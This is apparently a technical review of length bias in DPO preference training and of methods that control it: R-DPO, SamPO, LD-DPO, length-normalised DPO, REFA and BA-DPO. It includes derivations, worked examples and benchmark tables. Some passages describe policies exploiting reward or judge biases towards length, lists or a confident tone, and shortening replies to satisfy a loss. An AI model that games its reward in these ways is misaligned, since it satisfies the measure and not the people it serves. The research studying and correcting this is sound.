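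Even a moderate reduction in the probability of stopping can lengthen replies considerably, because it applies at every possible stopping point. Suppose the reference model has a 50% chance of ending its reply after each paragraph, so its replies average two paragraphs. If DPO lowers the log-probability of stopping by 1 each time, the chance falls to about 18% and the average rises to 5.4 paragraphs. The KL divergence for a whole reply is only about 1.2. At beta 0.1, the penalty is 0.12, about the same as the reward gap between two replies when labellers prefer one of them 53% of the time.

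However, the reduction does not show that the loss is responsible. Each reply has one end-of-sequence token, regardless of length. DPO raises that token's probability in the chosen reply and lowers it in the rejected reply, with the same weight, so summation gives the token no special disadvantage. If rejected replies tend to be shorter, the model learns from the labels to avoid stopping after a short text.

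The loss could still affect length on its own, because DPO tends to make both replies in a pair less likely. When an ordinary word loses probability, another can replace it with little change in length, but when the end-of-sequence token loses probability at the point where a training reply ends, the model is more likely to continue. A general fall in the probability of training replies could therefore lengthen the output even if the labels favoured neither long nor short replies. It could also shorten the output, because some of the probability lost by ordinary words in the middle of a reply can go to the end-of-sequence token. Liu and colleagues did not vary the labels to test which effect is larger.

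In their comparison, removing the reference model doubled the length of replies even though the labels stayed the same, so the form of the loss can affect length. But the labels in both runs favoured longer replies, so the comparison cannot show what either loss would do with labels that were neutral about length.

### Rewards on the policy's own replies

In RLHF, a reward model can misjudge unfamiliar text and reward the policy for writing too much. Ordinary DPO scores only the replies in the dataset, so this explanation does not apply to it directly. Park and colleagues still argue that something similar happens in DPO, because its implicit reward extrapolates badly.

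Their evidence is that length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in the implicit reward on the policy's own replies, but little or none on the preference data. The result for the policy's own replies also held for models trained with a length penalty. With a strong penalty, the implicit reward was higher for shorter replies in the preference data, but still rose with length on the policy's own replies.

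Any policy that had moved away from its reference would show some of this contrast, because the log-ratios on its own replies tend to add up with length. Ferrara and colleagues measured an average log-ratio of 0.033 per token for their 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model after DPO and 0.018 for Llama 3.1 8B. At beta 0.1, an extra 100 tokens would add about 0.33 to the implicit reward for the Qwen model and about 0.18 for Llama, whether or not the labels favoured length.

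For replies that the reference model would write, by contrast, the expected log-ratio at each position is zero or negative, so longer replies tend to have lower totals. Park and colleagues used replies from the preference data, which should resemble the reference model's own if its supervised fine-tuning used similar text. A slight preference for longer replies in the labels could then offset this tendency and leave almost no correlation between length and total log-ratio. This would also explain why the penalised models showed the same contrast.

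The correlation also does not show which causes the other. DPO computes the implicit reward from the policy's probabilities, so if a policy has become more likely to write long replies for any reason, those replies will have higher implicit rewards. A useful control would be a policy trained on labels that are neutral about length. If length explained as much of the variation in that policy's implicit reward, the 30% to 46% would be weak evidence of extrapolation.

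Extrapolation may still contribute to the lengthening. Many replies from Park and colleagues' models were far longer than the replies in the data, which therefore had few labels that could have trained the policy to avoid such lengths. But the error would still start from a slight preference in the labels for longer replies.

### Length and Markdown under the same labels

In the MultiPref results, the pairs, annotators, loss and strength of preference are the same for both features, and only the feature that Ferrara and colleagues measured changes.

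| | Qwen 0.5B, before → after DPO | Llama 3.1 8B, before → after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 289 → 385 | 310 → 378 |
| Share of replies with Markdown | 58.3% → 61.8% | 56.0% → 56.7% |

Length clearly increased in both models, but the share of responses with Markdown rose by less than the uncertainty across three training runs (about five percentage points for the Qwen model and three for the Llama model). This difference could mean that the loss favours length in particular.

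But a rise in tokens and a rise in a percentage are not directly comparable. Both can be roughly converted to log-odds. The Qwen model's change in Markdown is an increase of 0.15. For length, the conversion uses the share of new replies that are longer than the old median. If reply lengths followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation equal to the old average, 289 tokens, the extra 96 tokens would raise that share from 50% to 63%, an increase of 0.53. On this assumption, length changed more than three times as much as Markdown, and also more than 0.38, the upper end of Markdown's 95% interval. A smaller standard deviation would make the change in length larger. The difference in units is therefore unlikely to explain the whole contrast.

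The labels could explain much of the rest, because the two replies differed in length more than twice as often as in formatting. DPO had also learned the preference for Markdown, even though the outputs barely showed it. Ferrara and colleagues measured how accurately the implicit reward predicted held-out labels. Accuracy was higher on pairs that differed in length than on pairs that did not, by 12.6 percentage points for the Qwen model and 9.5 points for the Llama model. For Markdown, the gaps were 6.6 and 6.7 points.

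Ferrara and colleagues reweighted the outputs to match the reference model's distribution of lengths, so that shorter replies alone could not lower the share of replies containing Markdown. The Markdown figures therefore also exclude any increase that comes from writing longer replies.

Another of their results is harder to attribute to the labels. In the Qwen model, their method of modelling annotators' bias reduced the 12.6-point difference in accuracy to between 0 and 2 points, yet replies were still about 50 tokens longer than the reference model's. The loss may have caused this remaining increase, but it may also reflect differences in length too small to count under their definition of a long reply, or better content that took more words.

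### An experiment that would separate the causes

Most existing experiments have changed either the labels or the loss, but not both. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* changed the source of the labels, and Liu and colleagues removed the reference model from the loss. Both changes affected length, but the experiments used different models and data, and neither used labels that were neutral with respect to length.

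A better experiment would vary both the labels and the loss. Researchers could collect pairs of correct solutions of different lengths to problems with checkable answers, and label them so that the longer solution wins in 60%, 50% or 40% of pairs. For each set of labels, they would train the same starting model with the ordinary DPO loss and, separately, with a length-normalised version. They would need to repeat each run several times and compare reply lengths at equal KL divergence, since normalisation also changes how far the policy can move at a given beta.

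If the labels are the main cause, replies should lengthen at 60%, stay about the same at 50% and shorten at 40% under both losses. If summation lengthens replies by itself, they should lengthen at 50% under ordinary DPO but not under the normalised loss. The calculation with a shared log-ratio suggests a mixture of the two, with no change at 50% but larger changes at 60% and 40% under ordinary DPO than under the normalised loss. Measuring the probability of the end-of-sequence token after the same texts would show whether the models had become less likely to stop even when the labels were neutral.

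A test that needs fewer resources would be to train a model twice on one ordinary dataset, with every label reversed the second time. Any part of the change in length caused by the labels should reverse too, while any part caused by the loss should stay the same. If replies grew by 100 tokens with the original labels and shrank by 40 with the reversed ones, the labels would account for 70 tokens of the growth and the loss for 30, assuming the two effects add. Lu and colleagues' subsets resemble this design, but they contain different prompts and replies, so the content changes along with whether longer or shorter replies are preferred.

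## Changing the loss to control length

A developer can try to shorten replies without knowing whether the labels or the loss made them longer. Several methods from 2024 leave the preference pairs unchanged and alter how the loss treats length. R-DPO penalises every token, SamPO and LD-DPO limit how much the extra tokens in a longer reply count, and length-normalised DPO averages the log-ratios instead of summing them.

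### A price for every token

Park and colleagues derive R-DPO by subtracting a length penalty from the objective that RLHF and DPO share:

average of [ r(x,y) − α · |y| ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the reply and α is the price of one token, in units of reward. The derivation runs as it does for DPO, with r(x,y) − α|y| in place of r(x,y), and gives the optimal policy

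π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( [ r(x,y) − α|y| ] / β ) / Z(x)

Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β · log[ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + α|y| + β · log Z(x)

The labels still reflect r, the reward without the penalty. The Bradley–Terry model therefore compares two expressions of this form, the Z(x) terms cancel, and the loss for one pair is

L_R-DPO = −log σ( margin + α · (|y⁺| − |y⁻|) )

The plus sign penalises long chosen replies, although it looks like a bonus for them. When the chosen reply is longer than the rejected one, the pair counts as partly learned before training starts, so its weight in the gradient falls. At α = 0.01, a pair whose chosen reply is 50 tokens longer starts with a weight of 0.38 instead of 0.5. If the chosen reply is 50 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.62.

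### The penalty as a choice of reference

The extra term can move inside the logarithm:

β · log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + α|y| = β · log[ π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) · exp(−α|y|/β) ) ]

R-DPO is therefore ordinary DPO with a different reference, which gives each reply the probability π_ref(y|x) · exp(−α|y|/β), apart from a constant that cancels between the two replies. At α = 0.01 and β = 0.1, each extra token reduces a reply's weight in the reference by about 10%, and 50 extra tokens reduce it by a factor of e⁵, or about 150. The length penalty thus shifts the reference towards shorter replies. Deleting the reference is equivalent to using a uniform one, which favours long text.

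Beta divides both the reward and the penalty, so a penalty that exactly offsets a preference for length does so at every beta. In the earlier example, labellers prefer a long reply 55% of the time, which is a reward gap of 0.20. If that reply has 20 more tokens than the short one, an α of 0.01 cancels the gap, and the optimal share of long replies stays at the reference's 30%. If it has 50 more tokens, the penalty exceeds the gap, and at beta 0.1 the share falls to about 2%. The penalty is the same whether the extra tokens are useful content or padding.

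At the exact optimum, Park and colleagues' settings would make replies far too short. By the estimate used earlier for the gap in average length, the labels in the dialogue data imply a reward of only about 0.0007 per token, so an α of 0.01 is about 14 times too large. If reply lengths follow an exponential distribution, the optimal policy at beta 0.1 would average fewer than 10 tokens. But the models they trained wrote slightly longer replies than the SFT model, so training evidently stopped far from the optimum. The penalty probably worked mainly by changing which pairs had the most influence on training.

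### What the penalty gained

For the dialogues, Park and colleagues compared values of α up to 0.01, but used 0.1 in the penalised run they followed through training. For the summaries, they report 0.05 in one place and 0.2 and 0.5 in another. The most plausible value is 0.05, since with α at 0.5 and β at 0.1, a single extra token would cut the reference model's weight on a response by a factor of e⁵, or about 148.

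At the same beta, the penalty shortened replies substantially. The win rate rose a little on the dialogues and fell a little on the summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. The larger gains mentioned earlier, close to 20% on the dialogues and 15% on the summaries, appear only at matched length, when a penalised model with a low beta is compared with an unpenalised one at beta 0.5. The benefit of R-DPO is therefore that a developer can let the policy move further from the reference model without getting longer replies.

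Park and colleagues point out that the method needs an explicit penalty function. A policy that can no longer gain from length might still exploit the judge's bias towards lists or a confident tone, and a developer would need a separate penalty for each.

### Counting equal numbers of tokens

Lu and colleagues remove the difference in the number of terms directly. Let T_m be the length of the shorter reply in a pair. At each step, SamPO draws T_m tokens at random from each reply and sums only their log-ratios:

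margin = β · Σ (log-ratios of T_m tokens from y⁺) − β · Σ (log-ratios of T_m tokens from y⁻)

The shorter reply keeps all its tokens. In the earlier example of a 400-token and a 200-token reply, DPO gives a margin of 0.4 or −0.4, while SamPO gives zero.

A random sample of T_m tokens has an expected sum of T_m times the reply's average log-ratio. SamPO's expected margin is therefore

β · T_m · ( average log-ratio of y⁺ − average log-ratio of y⁻ )

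Sampling in this way in effect compares per-token averages, with an effective beta that grows with the length of the shorter reply and some noise from the sampling. Lu and colleagues also tried averaging over all the tokens and multiplying by the mean length of the two replies to keep the margin at its usual size. They prefer sampling because averaging removes the variation between tokens.

The table gives their results after training on UltraFeedback. The benchmark score is the average over the same five tests as before. The win rate and length are both from AlpacaEval 2. The win rate is length-controlled, and length is the average number of tokens per response.

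| Method | Tulu 2 13B, benchmarks | Win rate | Length | Llama 3 8B Instruct, benchmarks | Win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.69 | 9.99% | 262 | 61.09 | 22.92% | 421 |
| DPO | 52.80 | 15.02% | 372 | 62.76 | 23.20% | 422 |
| SamPO | 52.99 | 17.60% | 339 | 64.18 | 32.01% | 375 |
| SamPO with an updated reference | 53.36 | 17.52% | 347 | 65.55 | 35.14% | 377 |
| Averaged log-ratios | 52.40 | 14.53% | 283 | – | – | – |

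SamPO's replies were about 10% shorter than DPO's for both models, and its win rates were higher. The size of the gain on Llama 3 is hard to interpret because DPO barely improved that model, which suggests DPO was run with an unsuitable setting. Tulu 2's replies were still 29% longer after SamPO than before training. Using equal token counts removes the effect of length on the sum over tokens, but it doesn't remove any preference for longer replies in the labels.

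Lu and colleagues also found that SamPO does not always shorten replies. With Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues, SamPO's replies averaged 113 tokens, compared with 250 for DPO, and its win rate over the SFT model was 82.8%, compared with 74.5% for DPO. On the Reddit summaries, SamPO's replies were longer, averaging 70 tokens compared with 54. Its win rate was also higher, at 65.7% compared with 61.0%, but with 256 prompts that difference is only about one standard error.

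They also tested a much larger model, based on Qwen1.5-72B, with human judges in place of GPT-4. For each of three tasks, 30 annotators marked replies to 500 to 1,000 difficult cases as acceptable or incorrect. On average, 70.0% of replies were acceptable before preference training, 72.0% after DPO and 78.2% after SamPO. The largest difference between DPO and SamPO was in logical reasoning, where 73.3% and 83.6% of replies were acceptable, respectively. These figures measure only quality, so they do not show whether SamPO also shortened this model's replies.

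### Discounting the longer reply's extra tokens

LD-DPO, the method that Liu, Bai and colleagues propose, counts every token but discounts those beyond the length of the shorter reply. It replaces the log-probability of a reply with

log π̂(y|x) = Σ log π(y_t | x, y_<t) for t ≤ T_m, plus δ · Σ log π(y_t | x, y_<t) for t > T_m

The discount δ, which the paper calls α, lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to R-DPO's α. Setting δ = 1 gives ordinary DPO. At δ = 0, only the first T_m tokens of each reply count, whereas SamPO may sample tokens from anywhere in the longer reply.

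The formula modifies the policy's probability, and its effect depends on whether the reference's probability changes in the same way. If it does, the extra tokens' log-ratios count for less. If the reference keeps its full probability, the margin no longer starts at zero. For example, if the chosen reply has 50 extra tokens with an average log-probability of −1, δ is 0.5 and beta is 0.1, the discount raises the margin by 0.5 × 50 × 0.1 = 2.5 before any training, and the pair's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.08. If the rejected reply has the extra tokens instead, the weight rises to 0.92. R-DPO with an α of 0.05 would give the same starting weights.

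One of their experiments fits the second version better. Discounting only the rejected replies shortened Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers on AlpacaEval 2 from DPO's 393 tokens to 351. A higher weight for pairs with long rejected replies would explain the shorter answers. If the discount only made the extra tokens count for less, it should have weakened the pressure against long rejected replies and lengthened the answers. Discounting only the chosen replies gave 352 tokens, and discounting both gave 308.

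Liu, Bai and colleagues trained six models on UltraFeedback at beta 0.1. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

| Starting model | Before | DPO | R-DPO | SamPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Base | 6.56% (220) | 6.70% (266) | 7.64% (198) | 8.80% (259) | 10.37% (208) |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 23.46% (452) | 25.52% (487) | 26.27% (461) | 26.09% (484) | 28.20% (449) |
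| Llama 3 8B Base | 8.40% (167) | 12.58% (235) | 12.15% (155) | 14.62% (200) | 16.82% (144) |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 38.28% (326) | 40.21% (393) | 41.07% (318) | 40.77% (368) | 44.00% (308) |
| Qwen2 7B Base | 7.62% (173) | 10.20% (204) | 8.79% (168) | 10.89% (187) | 12.14% (155) |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 34.09% (373) | 35.63% (437) | 38.85% (365) | 37.05% (399) | 40.88% (356) |

LD-DPO had the highest win rate for every model. Its replies were 8% to 39% shorter than DPO's, and shorter than the starting model's in all six cases. LD-DPO also scored highest on MT-Bench for every model, though its lead over DPO was at most 0.24 points on a ten-point scale.

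However, the comparison favours LD-DPO. Liu, Bai and colleagues tried ten values of δ for LD-DPO and reported the best result, but they tested DPO with only one beta, 0.1, which is well above the values that worked best for DPO on UltraFeedback in other sweeps. One of the ten values was δ = 1, which makes LD-DPO identical to DPO, so the best LD-DPO result could hardly have been worse than DPO's.

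The method's weakness is that δ must be tuned for each model. The best value was 0.3 for Llama 2 Chat, 0.5 for Llama 3 Instruct and 0.6 for Qwen2 Instruct, and it was 0.1 to 0.2 lower for the Base models. For Llama 3 Instruct, reply length fell sharply as δ dropped from 1 to 0.5 and changed little below that, but the win rate peaked at 0.5 and declined as δ dropped further. Liu, Bai and colleagues conclude that the extra tokens contain information about quality, which a small δ discards.

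### Averaging the log-ratio

Length-normalised DPO divides each reply's log-ratio by its number of tokens:

L_LN-DPO = −log σ( (β/|y⁺|) · log[ π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ] − (β/|y⁻|) · log[ π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ] )

Unlike SimPO, length-normalised DPO keeps the reference model and has no target margin. Its origin is unclear, because some papers credit it to Meng and colleagues (2024) and others to Ahrabian and colleagues (2024). The names can also mislead, since Lu and colleagues list R-DPO as "Length-normed DPO" in their tables.

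The next table shows, for each loss, the score of a 400-token reply minus that of a 200-token reply. A positive number means that the longer reply already scores higher. In the first case, every token has a log-ratio of 0.02. In the second, the first 100 tokens have 0.05 and later ones 0.005, to reflect Qi and colleagues' finding that DPO changes early tokens most. Beta is 0.1 for the summed losses and 30 for the averaged one, so that their scales match at 300 tokens.

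| Loss | Equal log-ratios | Larger log-ratios early on |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| LD-DPO, δ = 0.5 for both models | +0.20 | +0.05 |
| SamPO, on average | 0 | −0.23 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 0 | −0.34 |

Averaging removes the effect of length only when log-ratios are equally large throughout a reply. If they are positive and shrink towards the end, the average is lower for a longer reply, and both averaging and SamPO overcorrect. If they are negative, as they often are on training replies, and shrink in magnitude, the average is higher for a longer reply. We can't predict from this how long the policy's own replies will be.

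### A beta on another scale

Length-normalised DPO divides β by the reply's length, |y|, so β/|y| is the value to compare with β in ordinary DPO. Recipes for the length-normalised loss often set β to 5, which would be very large in ordinary DPO.

| Reply length in tokens | β/\|y\| at β = 5 | Total log-ratio for an implicit reward of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 20 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 100 |
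| 2,000 | 0.0025 | 400 |
| 10,000 | 0.0005 | 2,000 |

An implicit reward of 1 requires an average log-ratio of 0.2 per token at every length. The reference model therefore constrains each token equally at every length, but constrains the whole reply less as the reply gets longer. In a pair of replies with 100 and 500 tokens, the same change in total log-ratio changes the implicit reward of the shorter reply five times as much. This also applies to the end-of-sequence token, so the preference label has more influence on the probability of stopping in the shorter reply.

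*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) converts an ordinary beta to a length-normalised one by multiplying it by the median reply length in the training data. An ordinary beta of 0.05 becomes 18.2 on a dataset with a median of 364.5 tokens and 13.6 on one with a median of 272. Conversely, a normalised beta of 5 corresponds to ordinary betas of about 0.014 and 0.018 on those datasets, close to the best ordinary betas that Liu, Liu and Cohan found on UltraFeedback. Comparing length-normalised DPO at a beta of 5 with ordinary DPO at 0.1 therefore changes how strongly the model is held to the reference as well as how length is treated, and either could account for a better score.

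### A preference for length survives the average

Dividing by length also changes the optimum. With unlimited data, the loss determines every reply's average log-ratio up to a constant c(x) that depends only on the prompt:

(β/|y|) · log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] = r(x,y) − c(x)

Solving for the policy gives

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( |y| · [ r(x,y) − c(x) ] / β )

where c(x) takes the value that makes the probabilities add up to one. If the labels favour no reply over any other, all rewards are equal, and the policy stays at the reference. Averaging therefore adds no preference for length of its own in this case.

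Averaging does not remove a preference for length from the labels either. Suppose the short and long replies in the two-reply example have 100 and 200 tokens, and beta is 15, which is 0.1 times their mean length. The optimal policy then writes the long reply about 72% of the time, compared with 76% under ordinary DPO and 30% under the reference. R-DPO can cancel such a preference because it subtracts a length penalty from the reward, whereas averaging only changes the units in which the policy learns the preference.

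The formula also multiplies r(x,y) − c(x) by the reply's length. At beta 5, a 100-token reply whose reward exceeds c(x) by 0.05 becomes 2.7 times as probable, and a 500-token reply with the same reward becomes about 150 times as probable. When the reward is below c(x), the longer reply's probability falls by a larger factor. At the optimum, length normalisation would therefore favour long replies among the good ones and short replies among the bad ones. As with ordinary DPO, real training stops well before the optimum.

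### From Tülu 3 to the recipes of 2026

Length-normalised DPO spread largely through open training recipes. *Tulu 3* (2024), the successor to Tulu 2, compared it with DPO and SimPO. Only length-normalised DPO improved on the starting checkpoint overall, so the developers tuned it further and chose a beta of 5, with sequences of up to 2,048 tokens. The result supports the method for that data and model, though the other two methods did not receive the extra tuning.

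*Olmo 3* (2025) used the same loss and beta for its 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter reasoning models and its 7-billion-parameter chat model. Its developers varied the learning rate and the number of pairs but kept beta fixed, although they allowed sequences of 8,000 to 16,000 tokens. If the replies were several times longer than those in Tülu 3, a beta of 5 constrained each whole reply to the reference model several times less tightly. Wu and Echarghaoui also made length-normalised DPO their default in 2025.

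By late 2026, researchers were treating a beta of 5 as standard. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the summed loss for its standard DPO runs and the averaged loss, with a beta of 5, for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026), in *Limite 1B*, a technical report from November, also chose 5 for a one-billion-parameter model that solves maths problems. They trained for 140 updates of 128 pairs each and allowed sequences of up to 65,536 tokens. For a 10,000-token solution, their beta acts like a beta of 0.0005 in the summed loss, a tenth of the value at which tulu-2-7b produced degenerate text in Liu, Liu and Cohan's sweep. A short run limits how far the policy can move, which may be why such a weak constraint was usable.

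Prignano and colleagues say that averaging stops the preference signal from favouring shorter or longer replies. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) gives a similar reason for using it on Qwen3.5-4B, where 447 of the 647 preference pairs concerned style and a policy could otherwise have satisfied those preferences through length alone. Averaging does correct for the number of terms in the sum, but if one style is consistently shorter, the policy can still learn that style and its replies will get shorter. The study's beta of 0.5 is less unusual than it seems, because the replies in its other pairs had only seven or eight words, and at ten tokens a beta of 0.5 with averaging acts like an ordinary beta of 0.05 without it.

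Not every comparison favours averaging. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) tested it on Mistral 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. On the original AlpacaEval, which does not adjust for length, the plain averaged loss scored 0.4 to 1.6 points below DPO for all three models. Adding a regulariser to the averaged loss raised its length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 0.7 to 1.9 points. These differences are small, and a raw win rate may reward longer replies, but the results don't show the clear advantage that Tülu 3 reported.

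### Satisfying the loss by stopping early

Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *REFA*, object that length normalisation replaces one shortcut with another. They start from the conjecture that for some coherent replies, though not all, the average token tends to become more predictable as the reply gets longer. On UltraFeedback, the average negative log-probability per token fell with length for both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

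Methods such as SimPO lower the average log-probability of rejected replies. Gupta and colleagues argue that if shorter replies have a lower average, the policy can reduce the loss by shortening poor replies, without learning what is wrong with them.

The argument applies less directly to training on a fixed dataset, where the length of a rejected reply cannot change. The policy can still raise the probability of the end-of-sequence token partway through the reply, which lowers the probability of every word that would have followed, but it can do this with a summed loss too. The conjecture compares replies of different lengths, so it fits best when the policy writes new replies for each round of training.

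The objection also applies more to reference-free methods than to length-normalised DPO, although Gupta and colleagues name both. The reference model also gives tokens in longer replies higher probability on average, so much of the trend should cancel in DPO's log-ratio, but SimPO has no reference model to cancel it. When Lu and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with SimPO on Anthropic's dialogues, its replies averaged 15 tokens, and one was "Sure!" where the preferred reply offered to provide links. The short replies fit the concern about stopping early, though other features of SimPO could also explain them.

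REFA, the proposed remedy, acts on the end-of-sequence token. Its main loss has no reference model and compares several replies to a prompt at once. The score s(y) is beta times the average log-probability per token, Y⁺ is the set of replies rated above the mean for that prompt, and Y⁻ contains the rest:

L = −log[ Σ_{Y⁺} exp(s(y)) / ( Σ_{Y⁺} exp(s(y)) + γ · Σ_{Y⁻} exp(s(y)) ) ] + R

The factor γ sets how much the low-rated replies count. The added term R penalises the probability of ending a reply early:

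R = λ · Σ P(end-of-sequence token at position |y|) · max(0, target length − |y|)

The target is the length of the longest reply to the same prompt. If the longest reply has 500 tokens, a 200-token reply adds to the loss 300λ times the probability of stopping at its actual end. The term is meant to correct replies that are too short, but it sums over good replies as well as bad ones, so it also discourages the policy from stopping where a short, good answer stopped. This brings back some pressure towards long replies. Replies got longer on average as λ rose, and a moderate value of 0.00005 gave the best balance for Mistral 7B.

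Gupta and colleagues offer two other loss terms for developers who want shorter or more predictable replies. The first rewards the policy for giving a high probability to stopping where the training replies stop. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, replies got steadily shorter as the weight on this term increased, while the length-controlled win rate peaked at a weight of about 0.1. The second term penalises stopping before a fixed token budget and rewards stopping after it. Average lengths moved towards budgets of 128 to 512 tokens, but enforcing a budget too strictly lowered the win rate.

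With existing UltraFeedback pairs, REFA's main version had length-adjusted scores on AlpacaEval 2 of 22.8% starting from Mistral 7B Base and 25.6% starting from Llama 3 8B Base. SimPO scored 21.5% and 22.0%, but Gupta and colleagues took those figures from the SimPO paper. REFA also learned from more than two replies per prompt, so its higher scores can't be attributed to the end-of-sequence term alone.

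Llama 3 8B Instruct's length-controlled win rate rose from 37.4% to 52.2% over three rounds of training on its own new replies, while its raw win rate rose from 38.7% to 60.3%. The gap grew from 1.3 to 8.1 points, which suggests that part of the raw gain came from longer replies.

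## Correcting the labels, and testing what replaces length

R-DPO, SamPO and LD-DPO control length without estimating how strongly the annotators favoured it. Others estimate that preference from the labels and remove it before the policy learns it. Ferrara and colleagues did this in September 2026 with bias-adjusted DPO (BA-DPO), the method behind the MultiPref results described earlier. Other researchers change the preference pairs themselves. One objection to both approaches is that a policy that can no longer gain from length may exploit some other feature.

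### A learned term for bias

BA-DPO adds one term to the DPO margin:

L_BA-DPO = −log σ( margin + θ · (δ⁺ − δ⁻) )

The developer declares an attribute, such as length. δ⁺ is 1 if the chosen reply has the attribute and 0 if it does not, and δ⁻ is defined the same way for the rejected reply. In the MultiPref test, a long reply is again one with at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. The number θ is the annotators' bias towards the attribute. Training adjusts θ together with the policy, and the finished model does not use it. If θ is fixed at zero, the loss is the ordinary DPO loss.

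A pair's weight in the gradient becomes σ(−margin − θ · (δ⁺ − δ⁻)). In MultiPref, the long reply won 73% of the judgements in which one reply counted as long. Under ordinary DPO, every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, so the total pull towards long replies is 0.73 × 0.5 = 0.365 and the total pull away from them is 0.27 × 0.5 = 0.135. If θ is 0.99, the log-odds of that 73%, a pair starts with a weight of 0.27 when the long reply won and 0.73 when it lost. Both pulls are then about 0.197, so they cancel.

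With θ at 0.99, every win by a long reply would count as bias. In training, θ settled at about 0.8 for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.7 for Llama 3.1 8B, so the policy still learned part of the preference. The 1.5 threshold also leaves 41% of the judgements uncorrected. Counting the longer reply in every pair as long would leave almost no pairs for learning about quality separately from length, because 99.5% of them differ at least slightly in length.

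R-DPO's loss has the same form, with α · (|y⁺| − |y⁻|) in place of the bias term, where the developer sets α by hand. This term grows with every extra token, whereas BA-DPO adds the same amount for every pair that differs in the attribute. At an α of 0.005, R-DPO's term reaches 0.8 when the replies differ by 160 tokens.

BA-DPO can use one bias for all annotators, or a shared average plus an individual deviation for each annotator. The two versions gave similar policies, so a developer does not need to know who made each judgement. A third version with 227 separate biases and no shared average removed only 17% of the length that DPO had added. Only one annotator's judgements update each bias in that version, so the average of the biases moves too slowly.

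### The test on MultiPref

Ferrara and colleagues trained each model for 1,000 steps at beta 0.1, with three runs per method, and measured the replies to 300 held-out prompts. They set R-DPO's α to 0.005. The table gives average lengths in tokens and the share of DPO's added length that each method removed.

| Method | Qwen 0.5B, length | Removed | Held-out gap | Llama 3.1 8B, length | Removed | Held-out gap |
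|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 289 | – | – | 310 | – | – |
| DPO | 385 | – | 12.6 | 378 | – | 9.5 |
| BA-DPO, one bias | 341 | 45% | 1.9 | 344 | 50% | 3.4 |
| BA-DPO, average plus deviations | 335 | 51% | 0.1 | 347 | 46% | 4.6 |
| R-DPO | 311 | 77% | −4.0 | 317 | 89% | −3.8 |
| SamPO | 421 | −38% | 8.8 | 383 | −7% | 6.1 |

The held-out gap is meant to show whether a correction went too far. It is the accuracy of the policy's implicit reward in predicting held-out labels on pairs that differ in length, minus its accuracy on the other pairs, in percentage points. A policy that has learned the annotators' preference for length predicts their labels best where the lengths differ, so its gap is positive. Ferrara and colleagues interpret a gap near zero as a successful correction and a negative gap as a bias towards short replies.

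By this measure, BA-DPO removed most of the bias, but it removed only about half of the added length. R-DPO removed more of the length but overcorrected. BA-DPO's policies had no greater KL divergence from the reference model than DPO's. A repeat on Mistral 7B gave a similar result. DPO added 82 tokens, and BA-DPO removed about half of them, though with only three runs the uncertainty was as large as 29 percentage points.

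SamPO's replies were longer than DPO's for the Qwen model, but the difference for Llama was within the variation between runs. Lu and colleagues found that SamPO's replies were shorter than DPO's in some experiments and longer in others. SamPO also moved the Qwen model further from the reference than DPO did, with a KL divergence of 0.044 per token compared with 0.033. Summing fewer tokens can make the margins smaller, so pairs keep more weight and training moves the policy further from the reference. This may explain part of the extra length.

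### What a gap of zero means

The accuracies behind the gap were low. In a related set of runs on the Qwen model, with an earlier version of the reference, DPO's implicit reward predicted 64.0% of the labels on pairs that differed in length and 52.1% on the rest. With BA-DPO, the figures were 52.6% and 51.6%, barely better than guessing. Most of what this small model had learned about the labels was therefore a preference for length. A policy that had learned nothing would also have a gap of zero, but a separate reward model rated BA-DPO's replies well above the reference model's and about level with DPO's, so the BA-DPO policy had learned something besides length.

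A gap of zero may also be the wrong target. If replies that differ greatly in length tend to differ more in quality, even an unbiased policy would predict their labels more easily. The correct gap would then be positive, and a method that reduced it to zero would have removed some of the quality signal.

R-DPO reversed the preference for longer replies only mildly. In the related runs, it correctly predicted 46.9% of the labels on pairs that differed in length, where always choosing the longer reply would score about 73% and always choosing the shorter one 27%. If the policy's preference for length did not depend on which reply the annotators had chosen, R-DPO favoured the longer reply in about 43% of these pairs, compared with 80% for DPO and 56% for BA-DPO. However, the replies that R-DPO's policies generated were still longer than the reference's, by 22 tokens for Qwen and 8 for Llama.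 R-DPO therefore appears to have overcorrected when judged by its implicit reward on existing replies, but not when judged by the length of new ones.

The main comparison tested R-DPO at only one value of α. Linear interpolation between DPO (α = 0, gap 12.6) and R-DPO (α = 0.005, gap −4.0) puts a gap of zero at an α of about 0.004, so tuning R-DPO might give a result close to BA-DPO's. BA-DPO's developers also ran the comparison, with one reward model as judge and one dataset with real annotators. An independent test with a tuned R-DPO would show whether learning the bias is better than setting a penalty per token.

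### Changing the pairs

The simplest way to correct the data is to balance the pairs by length, which helped on the Stack dataset in Singhal and colleagues' RLHF experiments. But on the RLCD dialogues, policies trained on balanced data won only 44% of comparisons with ordinary RLHF, according to *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 30 works on correcting such biases.

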